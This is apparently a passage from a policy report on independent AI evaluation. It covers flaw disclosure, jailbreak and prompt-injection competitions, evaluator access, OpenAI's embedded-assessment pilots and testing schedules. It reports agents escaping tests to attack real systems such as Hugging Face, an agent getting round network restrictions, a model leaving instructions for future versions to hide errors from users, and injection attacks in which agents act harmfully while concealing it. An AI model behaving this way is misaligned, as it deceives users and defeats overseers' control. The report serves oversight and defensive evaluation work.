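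Suppose the student finds that the shop's assistant will give out customers' addresses if someone words the request a certain way. The shop wrote the assistant's instructions, another company made the model, and hundreds of other shops may use the same model, so it isn't obvious whom the student should tell. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, raised this problem at the October 2024 workshop, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). He said that software testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but that his own practice with AI flaws was to write a paper and post it online.

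In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a more orderly process. The student would first fill in a standard form with the system tested, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, and the policy it violates. For a flaw in what a model writes, the student should also report how often the bad output appears, because "nine addresses in 200 attempts" is much more useful to an engineer than a single screenshot.

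The form would then go to a Disclosure Coordination Center, a new body that would work out who else is affected. It might alert the model's developer, the companies that host the model, other firms that build on it and government agencies. It would also set a date for telling the public, which it could postpone if a fix needed more time. Developers would accept anonymous reports through a reporting page, instead of offering only an email address as many companies do, and would stay in touch with the researcher until they had fixed the flaw.

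The argument for a central body depends on different models having the same flaws, and there is good evidence that they do. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. A researcher who reports a flaw to only one developer may therefore leave many others exposed.

But with wider sharing, every extra recipient could leak the flaw before everyone has fixed it, and some companies will take much longer than others. The Center would also have to decide which reports were urgent, without an agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. The proposal's contributors include people from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell reporting services and could gain business from it, though their experience with software flaws is useful here.

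### Bounties and public competitions

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Longpre and Appel complained that developers often limited their bounties to security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. This has started to change. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for serious risks of abuse or harm that don't count as security vulnerabilities, and the Future of Life Institute says Meta's bounties cover catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered rewards for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information, but only to approved applicants who sign non-disclosure agreements.

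A bounty can reveal a flaw but not how common it is, because nobody gets paid for reporting failed attempts. A competition on a single platform can record failed attempts too. Gray Swan and UK AISI describe a large one in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). For about a month in spring 2025, anyone could try to make unnamed AI agents with simulated tools leak private data or take forbidden actions. Participants won prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break an agent. AI judges ruled on each entry, and participants could appeal to human experts from government institutes.

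Dziemian and colleagues report on a later three-week competition that was limited to prompt injection and used a stricter rule. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and an AI judge scored the reply.

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
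| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |

Participants broke every model in both competitions. Between 3% and 4% of attempts succeeded in each competition, and in the later one the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. In the later competition, participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted succeeded.

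The ranking of models is only a rough guide, because participants could choose their targets and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran with reasoning on, while most other models ran with it off. The rates don't predict how often real attacks will work. Participants could see the agent's conversation, which a real attacker usually can't, but they couldn't adapt over several turns as a real attacker might.

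Competitions are cheap for their sponsors. In both competitions, the prize pool came to about $86 per participant and less than $5 per successful attack. But they aren't fully independent. Developers sponsored both, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the 2026 report. Anyone could enter, but the organisers and sponsors decided which models and scenarios to include. To the sponsors' credit, the results name their own models.

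Dziemian and colleagues promised regular new rounds to keep the results current, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in the harnesses that customers use, which it calls the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. That realism would address a weakness of the earlier competitions, which relied largely on simulated environments.

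### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

A student testing a model through an ordinary account often lacks the permission to attack it that competition entrants have. In 2024 the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many kinds of safety test, including jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator produced plagiarised images. Such suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees.

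A company could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who use a computer without authorisation or go beyond what the owner authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get round technical protections on copyrighted work. How these laws apply to attacks on AI models is complicated, but when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

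Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover research on bias or harmful advice, because neither is clearly a security flaw. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told CyberScoop that the policy's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

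It is hard to know how much research these rules have prevented. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal conversations with people in the field and acknowledge that this leaves out anyone who was deterred from the start. They also say OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. At the 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said real examples of abandoned research would help the case for legal protection, which suggests campaigners didn't have many.

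### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow the company's disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend their accounts. An independent review of applications and an appeals process would back the technical safe harbour. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

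The developers' obvious worry is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply convincingly that the legal promise would protect people based on what they do, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who stole data or sold an exploit would break the rules and lose the protection. The promise also wouldn't prevent criminal charges, which a company has no power to waive.

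This reply works less well for account suspensions. If someone is extracting instructions for a biological weapon, the company has to decide at once whether to cut them off, and a court case a year later would be too late. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, give them traceable access and take responsibility for any misuse. That seems sensible for the most dangerous subjects, although an unaffiliated researcher might struggle to find a sponsor. Advance approval would be excessive for testing whether a shop's AI assistant leaks invented addresses, and a fair appeals process should be enough.

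Another dispute is over who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, so researchers whose results embarrassed either company had to rely on that company's goodwill.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft. Cohere allowed stress testing but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer yet offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

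In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance says that this safe harbour covers robustness tests and attempts to bypass safety measures. It also says that a company should not decide alone what good faith means and may not withdraw protection retroactively. But companies have to opt in, whereas new customers get HackerOne's older protection for security research by default. Opting in doesn't expand the list of products that researchers may test.

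When HackerOne launched this safe harbour, CyberScoop described OpenAI and Anthropic as controlling outside research more tightly. Anthropic's policy limited researchers to the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, and required them to coordinate with the company before disclosing it. Those limits are reasonable for website vulnerabilities but seriously restrict robustness testing, because a researcher who stops at the first success can't estimate an attack success rate. In late 2026, a researcher's protection still depends heavily on whose model they test and what kind of flaw they are looking for.

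### Slow papers and small budgets

Even with full legal protection, academic papers would often describe models that customers no longer use. Dziemian and colleagues published quickly by academic standards, in March 2026, but their ranking covers Claude Opus 4.5 and the GPT-5 family. A bank choosing between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November can learn little from it about which is safer. The paper's methods, and its evidence that attacks transfer between models, will probably stay useful for longer.

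Small budgets push academics towards cheaper models or shorter tests. The Decoder puts the cost of a long test with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85, so running 100 tasks five times each would cost about $42,500, more than the entire prize pool of the later competition. The same work would cost about $600 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Some developers offer free credits, which help with the cost but make researchers depend on the company they are studying. Adan and colleagues count credits as only partial control over an evaluation, because the provider can withdraw them. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, researchers who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to keep testing without anyone's approval.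 The concern is still sound, because a researcher who needs the same credits for the next project has a reason to go easy on the company.

Career concerns create a similar pressure. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the 2024 proposal, Longpre said that researchers also worry about their chances of being hired by the companies they test. A philanthropic grant can replace company credits, but it can't remove that worry or stop the developer from closing the account.

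## What access evaluators get, from public interfaces to desks inside the company

Researchers with ordinary accounts have the least access of any evaluators, and embedded evaluators have the most. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal material. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have. These vary separately. For example, before GPT-6 Astra's release, Apollo Research could read some of the model's reasoning, which is unusually deep access, but had only three days with the model.

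### What each kind of access makes testable

Evaluators need only the public product to test the claim buyers care about most, which is that the version on sale withstands an attacker who has only an account. This adds little risk for the developer, although *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites studies in which people used ordinary API access to extract training data or copy a model's abilities. The main drawback for evaluators is that they can't start testing until the model is on sale. Charnock and colleagues add that usage caps may allow too few attempts for a statistically meaningful result, and that the product's filters hide what the underlying model can do.

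A version without filters or refusals solves that last problem. An evaluator can send the same requests to the model with and without its safeguards, and measure how much the safeguards block and whether the model can do anything dangerous without them. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. But a model without refusals will help anyone, including a dishonest evaluator or someone who has stolen an honest evaluator's password.

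METR also received Sol's raw reasoning, the text the model writes before it answers. This helps an evaluator tell whether a model that failed a task couldn't do it, declined to or deliberately did badly. Reasoning is also the most direct evidence of evaluation awareness. Without it, an evaluator will struggle to check a claim that a model behaves equally well when nobody is testing it. But if the reasoning leaks, one of the developer's rivals could train its own model on it.

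Evaluators with deeper access can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. Suppose the shop's assistant refuses to disclose an address in all 300 attempts. Its log-probabilities might still show a 0.2% chance each time of starting to comply, which the evaluator would otherwise need well over a thousand attempts to measure. Access to activations, the values inside the network as it processes a request, can also make red teaming more effective. With full access to the weights, an evaluator can retrain the model to test whether a thief could remove its refusals that way.

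Researchers have used log-probabilities alone to work out details of a model's architecture, and anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model. Developers can reduce these risks through structured access, in which evaluators run their analysis through an interface without receiving the weights.

Training records let evaluators test claims about why a model behaves as it does. OpenAI has given outsiders early checkpoints since GPT-4, but Apollo Research wants third parties to examine whole training runs, including intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint won't be enough to assess scheming. That seems right, because a model that has learned to hide a behaviour may pass a final test even if earlier records show the behaviour plainly. According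 to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator with only the released model might never have discovered this. Training records are also among a developer's most valuable secrets, because they would help a rival reproduce the model.

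Some safeguards depend on people, so evaluators cannot test them through access to the model alone. In September, OpenAI took hours to stop the agent that got round its network restrictions. To find out why, an evaluator would have to read internal messages and interview the staff on duty. This takes up employees' time and may expose confidential plans or embarrassing mistakes.

Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals and substantial information, for a release with a significant jump in capability. AL3 provides full access and comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the evaluation's result. With these levels, they try to define the "appropriate"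 access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires but doesn't specify.

The levels are useful shorthand, but AL1 is too broad for safeguard tests. AL1, or black-box access, applies whenever the evaluator sees only the model's text, so it includes both the student's paid account and METR's unfiltered version of Sol with raw reasoning. A report that gave only the type of model access would leave out most of the difference between them.

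A description of evaluators' access should include how long it lasts as well as its level. Apollo and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest category in Charnock and colleagues' scheme is more than 20 business days. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and find faults in their own set-up, which should reduce both false alarms and missed dangers.

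### What the developer risks

Developers often refuse access on security grounds, and outsiders can't easily tell a real concern from an excuse. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to make these concerns specific. They work with RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and drew on 39 experts, mostly through three online workshops in late 2025. They identify seven risks:

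- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- manipulation of the model;
- jailbreaks and other ways past its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive material;
- stolen or misused credentials;
- access that persists after it should have ended.

Hurel and colleagues' access–risk matrix pairs risks with six types of access, from sending queries to handling training data or computing infrastructure, and gives each combination an indicative severity rating. They also propose technical, procedural or contractual controls for each risk, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible.

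The matrix makes a blanket refusal harder to justify. Suppose an evaluator wants to query an unfiltered model for two weeks. The evaluator would have no access to the weights, so the developer couldn't reasonably object that they might leak. A stolen password is a reasonable worry, but the developer could address much of that risk by logging every request and having the account expire after two weeks.

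The severity ratings come from expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that they are not exhaustive. Google supported the project, and staff from leading developers joined the workshops, so the ratings may lean towards caution. The matrix covers only the risks of granting access, so a developer deciding whether to grant it should also consider what a more restricted evaluation would miss.

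*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need protection from developers, as well as the reverse. If an evaluator sends its attacks through the developer's servers, the developer could log them and train the next model to resist them. Cryptography or special hardware could in principle let an evaluator run a private test on a private model. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale.

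### How much access is enough?

Goyal and colleagues measured what an auditor gains from three resources. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and varied how much of the target model the probe could see (access), how many queries it got (data) and how many parameters it had (compute). They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

The probes had three tasks. The fairness task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers that the researchers had trained. The manipulation task was to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, using 1,500 more of these small classifiers. The lie-detection task was to judge whether replies from four open-weight language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, were lies.

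For the last two tasks, the score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen bad response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More queries | Larger probe | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 |
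| Manipulation | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes | Raises the average score from about 0.50 to 0.69 |
| Lies | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts | The layer nearest the output adds 0.13, and each deeper one 0.01 or less |

When more queries can make up for less access, a developer and an auditor can negotiate over how much of each the auditor gets. In lie detection, a probe with no view of the hidden layers scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. A probe that saw one hidden layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. A developer that won't reveal its activations could therefore offer more free queries instead, and the auditor would lose only part of the benefit. This wouldn't have worked in the manipulation task when the probe saw only the classifier's final prediction,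 because it did no better than guessing however many queries it had.

None of these tasks tests safeguards, but they suggest what such tests need. An attack success rate, like the fairness gap, is an average over a system's outputs, so an evaluator who already has a set of attacks would probably gain more from extra attempts than from seeing the model's internals. But an evaluator looking for a strong new attack can use activations to guide the search. Checking whether a model is hiding something is closer to lie detection, where a limited view of the internals helped a great deal.

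Access to a model's internals does not give auditors a working lie detector, because probes score much lower on types of lie they were not trained on. With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on the type they were trained on but only 0.67 on other types. On one type, the Llama and Mistral probes did about as well as guessing. More data often lowered scores on other types slightly, and more access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to one kind of lie.

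The tiny classifiers used in two of the tasks, with only five input features, are also a reason to treat the numbers as rough. So are the charts of trade-offs, which show the best of 64 runs on the test data. This overstates how well every combination performs, much as private entries inflate a developer's leaderboard results. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that makes a stronger case for deep access. Teams searched a model for a hidden objective, and a team with the weights and training data found it, while the team with only ordinary programming access did not.

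### The September pledges and the November pilots

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, a consultancy that also does business with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that makes tools for inspecting what happens inside them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff. What each organisation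 gets depends on its task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of each organization's pilot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's and Goodfire's terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Duration | Systems and records | Contact with OpenAI staff |
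|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, code, training data and training attempts | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably the monitoring systems later | Not reported | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | Not reported |
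| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Unwanted behaviour during training | Not reported | The model's internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

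These pilots give outside evaluators access they have rarely had. METR can see records from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The records should show whether those rewards encouraged cheating. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their controls. It can question intermediate checkpoints and see their rewards, which is close to the training-run assessment it had called for.

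METR has the most useful freedom because, within the one training run, it can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more. This lets it look for failures that nobody at OpenAI thought to ask about. Goodfire's role is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, where outsiders lend a developer their expertise. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

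### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Apollo is restricted to agreed claims, models and periods. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, although it agreed not to do so just because the information was unfavourable.

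In October, METR had proposed that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones found a footnote in OpenAI's announcement where the company conceded that the agreed scope would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

Critics object most strongly to the limits on talking to staff. In NPR's story on the pilots, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform the company before any substantive conversation. A worried engineer would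 probably hesitate to contact the team under this rule, even though the engineer may know which test the evaluators should run.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help develop best practices. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can seek a formal company statement to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

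Starting with narrow access has some merit. An evaluator testing one precise claim doesn't need every document in the company, and giving people only the access their task requires is ordinary security practice. Goyal and colleagues found that extra access can bring diminishing returns. A pilot may also reveal practical problems that are easier to fix with six visitors than with sixty.

The point about standards is weaker. The industry has not agreed on what an embedded evaluator should see, but the AI Evaluator Forum had already published a standard for minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document its own terms. More importantly, Altman's promise was to match the access of OpenAI's own safety researchers. OpenAI knows what they can read and whom they can talk to, so it didn't need an industry standard to give outsiders the same access.

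Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but he thinks the pilots clearly fall short of Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, which should show whether the current limits are temporary. Infobae reports that the assessment will cover how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

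### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much time and scope matter. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach. It covered only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

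The three investigators had far more material than they could read. According to METR's August report on the attack, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 3,900 per researcher per day on site. The team therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

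In six days, the investigation produced a useful public account of the attack that outsiders could not have written from the developer's summary alone, but there was too little time for people to check most of the evidence themselves. Apollo's pilot will provide roughly 500 working days of effort if all six people work full time, compared with 18 for this investigation.

The investigators could not query the main model involved in the breach, and more time would not have changed that. They could study what the agents had done and explain that failure, but they could not rerun the situation with different instructions, weaker monitoring or a less tempting target to see whether the model would do it again. As a result, they could not measure how robust the model was against similar failures. An evaluator investigating an incident needs both the logs and a working copy of the system that produced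 them.

### Keeping the test away from real systems

The 2026 Hugging Face attack began as a cybersecurity exercise but reached real systems, as Anthropic's cyber evaluations had in three cases that year. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. That is an allegation, and the 80 may include events unrelated to evaluations.

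These accidents share a pattern. Evaluators built an environment they believed was sealed, but a configuration error or a weakness left a way out. They put an agent with strong hacking skills inside, told it to attack something, and often removed the safeguards that would have made it refuse. The agent then treated a real system as part of the exercise, and the people in charge noticed late.

Better instructions help but can't replace isolation. Even with the more explicit instructions, Astra attacked targets outside UK AISI's exercises in 2 of 500 runs, so an evaluator who makes thousands of runs should expect some attacks on outside targets.

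Hurel and colleagues base their controls on established security principles, such as giving each user the least access possible and assuming that a breach will happen. Applied to the test environment, these principles suggest that an evaluator should secure at least the following:

- network connections, which should be off by default and which someone should check from inside the environment before every run;
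- passwords and accounts, which should work nowhere outside the test;
- target names and addresses, which should not match those of any real organisation;
- monitoring, which should be able to pause a run automatically instead of waiting for someone to answer an alert;
- logs, which someone should search after each test, with a plan for warning any outsider whom the agent has affected.

An agent that normally browses the web may perform worse when isolated from it, and an obviously artificial network may give the agent evidence that it is being tested. Evaluators can reduce both problems by giving the agent a recorded copy of part of the web, though such copies take work to build and go out of date.

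Evaluators must also decide whose computers to use. OpenAI runs its pilots in a secure environment on its own premises, where its security staff can help contain an agent. But a developer that runs the environment may be able to see the evaluator's questions. An evaluator that runs an unfiltered model on its own servers can keep more of its methods private, but it needs staff who can shut down an escaping agent at any hour.

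## How often models should be tested, and when

A robustness result describes how one version of a product held up against particular attackers at a particular time. The shop's result of no addresses disclosed in 300 attempts could be accurate in January and wrong by March. Evaluators can test once before release, at fixed intervals, after defined changes or continuously. The best schedule depends on what is likely to make the last result wrong.

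### Why results expire

The most obvious reason test results go out of date is a change in the product, such as an updated model or a loosened filter. Even an improvement can make old results obsolete, as Fable 5's new classifier did.

Attackers also learn new methods while a product stays the same. The weights of an open-weight model don't change after someone downloads them, but an attack published later may work on every copy. UK AISI therefore treats outside developments, including new software for building agents and new ways around safeguards, as reasons to test again.

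Tests also become outdated. The nonprofit METR wrote in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that most of the tasks behind its original time horizon took people eight hours or less, and that leading models could already complete many of them. A year later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track were getting harder to measure. Better methods can also show that an old result was wrong from the start, as adaptive attacks did with most of the 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

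Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. This is better than a fixed expiry date, because a product can change the day after a test or not for a year. But it works only if someone tells the people relying on the finding that the product has changed, and a shop that rents its model from another company may never hear about a small update.

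Evidence that a model is vulnerable usually stays valid longer than evidence that it is robust. A jailbreak that works will probably keep working until the developer fixes it, but any of the changes above can make the result of a failed attack out of date.

### Four schedules

| Schedule | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once before release | Faults present at launch, while the developer can still hold the product back | Later changes, new attacks and harm during earlier internal use | Days to several weeks, often while the launch waits |
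| Fixed intervals | Gradual decline, new attacks and weak company practices | Failures that do their damage between tests | Weeks of expert time per round, but easy to plan |
| After defined changes | Faults that a known change introduces | New attacks on an unchanged product, and changes nobody reported | Rises with the pace of updates |
| Continuously | Sudden changes in known behaviour, often within hours | Attacks that nobody has scripted | Little per run, but staff must answer the alarms |

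Testing before release has the most influence on the product, because the developer can still delay the release. But it doesn't address what the model does before then. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

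Reviews at fixed intervals work well for things that change slowly, such as who in a company can stop a launch, but badly for fast-changing models, partly because a careful review takes time. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out 16 weeks later, on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic may have heard this privately much sooner, but everyone else had to wait for the published review.

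Testing after defined changes puts the effort where new faults are most likely. UK AISI's list of triggers includes longer context windows (how much text a model can take in at once) and a service that lets customers train the model further. The main weakness is in defining which changes require a test, because a developer in a hurry has a reason to call a change minor, and a series of minor changes may add up to a major one without triggering a test. Evaluators can address the second problem by comparing each version with the last fully tested one, rather than with the version just before it.

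Continuous testing means running automated checks on the live product all the time. It can quickly detect a filter that someone has switched off by mistake. But frequent tests produce frequent false alarms. If a company runs 20 checks a day and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect one a day on average. Staff may start to ignore the alarms, or the company may raise the threshold and miss small but real declines.

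### How long a failure goes unnoticed

If a model's robustness is equally likely to fail at any moment, and a test every T months always detects the failure, the average delay before detection is T/2. The delay ranges from almost zero, for a failure just before a test, to almost T months, for one just after. The average is six months for annual tests, about six weeks for quarterly tests and three and a half days for weekly tests.

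Real tests sometimes miss. If each test independently catches the failure with probability d, there will be (1 − d)/d misses on average before a success, and each adds another T months. The average delay becomes

T/2 + T(1 − d)/d = T(1/d − 1/2).

An annual test that catches half of all failures each time takes 18 months on average to detect a failure after it appears. A weekly test that catches only a fifth takes four and a half weeks, so frequent testing seems far better even when each test is weaker.

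However, that comparison assumes that each weekly test has a fresh chance of finding the failure, which isn't true of a fixed list of attacks. If the list contains nothing like the new attack, it will miss the failure every week. Frequent automated tests shorten the delay for failures they can detect, but finding the others requires new attacks.

The time needed to publish a review adds to the delay. With annual reviews and a 16-week lag like the one between Anthropic's July models and METR's review, the public would wait an average of 42 weeks to hear of a failure, 26 for the next review and 16 for its publication.

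If the lead on Epoch AI's capability index changes hands about every seven weeks, a year between audits also covers about seven leading models. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic alone finished training three models that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The article also reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a company that used to test once a year would have to test about every six months (12 ÷ 1.9) to keep the amount of progress between tests the same.

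### A mixed schedule

No single schedule covers every kind of failure, so evaluators should combine several. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep assessments of slow-changing areas such as governance, reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fast. The delay calculation supports roughly the same division.

**A small automated suite should run on every change.** Whenever the shop altered the assistant, it would replay its 300 attempts to get an address, along with a set of ordinary refund requests to check whether a stricter filter had started turning away honest customers. It should also run the suite every week, because its supplier might update the model without saying so. A person should look at any significant drop in the results before a change goes live.

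**Every major change should prompt deep adversarial testing.** People would write new attacks, adapt them to the current defences and spend long enough to have a fair chance of success. The shop should decide beforehand what counts as major. The list should include a new model, a new tool that lets the assistant spend money or read new data, and the removal of a safeguard. It should also include a newly published attack that works on similar products, even if the shop has changed nothing.

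Reviewers would examine the whole company at fixed intervals, checking whether the tests took place, whether staff responded to alarms, and whether anyone reclassified a major change as minor. A shop could reasonably do this once a year, or more often if the law requires it. A company that trains powerful new models every couple of months needs more frequent reviews.

Invented figures show how much this could help. Suppose the automated suite catches half of all failures on the day they appear. Another 40% need deep testing, which major changes trigger about once a quarter, and the last 10% wait for the annual review. The average delay is then

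0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 26 = 5.2 weeks,

compared with 26 weeks for the annual review alone. The result is sensitive to the shares. If the suite caught only a fifth of failures and deep testing had to find 70%, the average would be about seven weeks, which is still much better than 26.

In 2024, UK AISI described a similar way to control the cost of testing before a release. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Worrying results trigger one to two weeks of partly manual work, and if those results are worrying too, several weeks of expert red teaming or studies with human participants. UK AISI called these tiers a work in progress and left open whether the light tests sometimes miss what the heavier ones would find. A clean automated result can therefore justify skipping the deep test after a small change, but not after a major one.

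### Testing against a launch date

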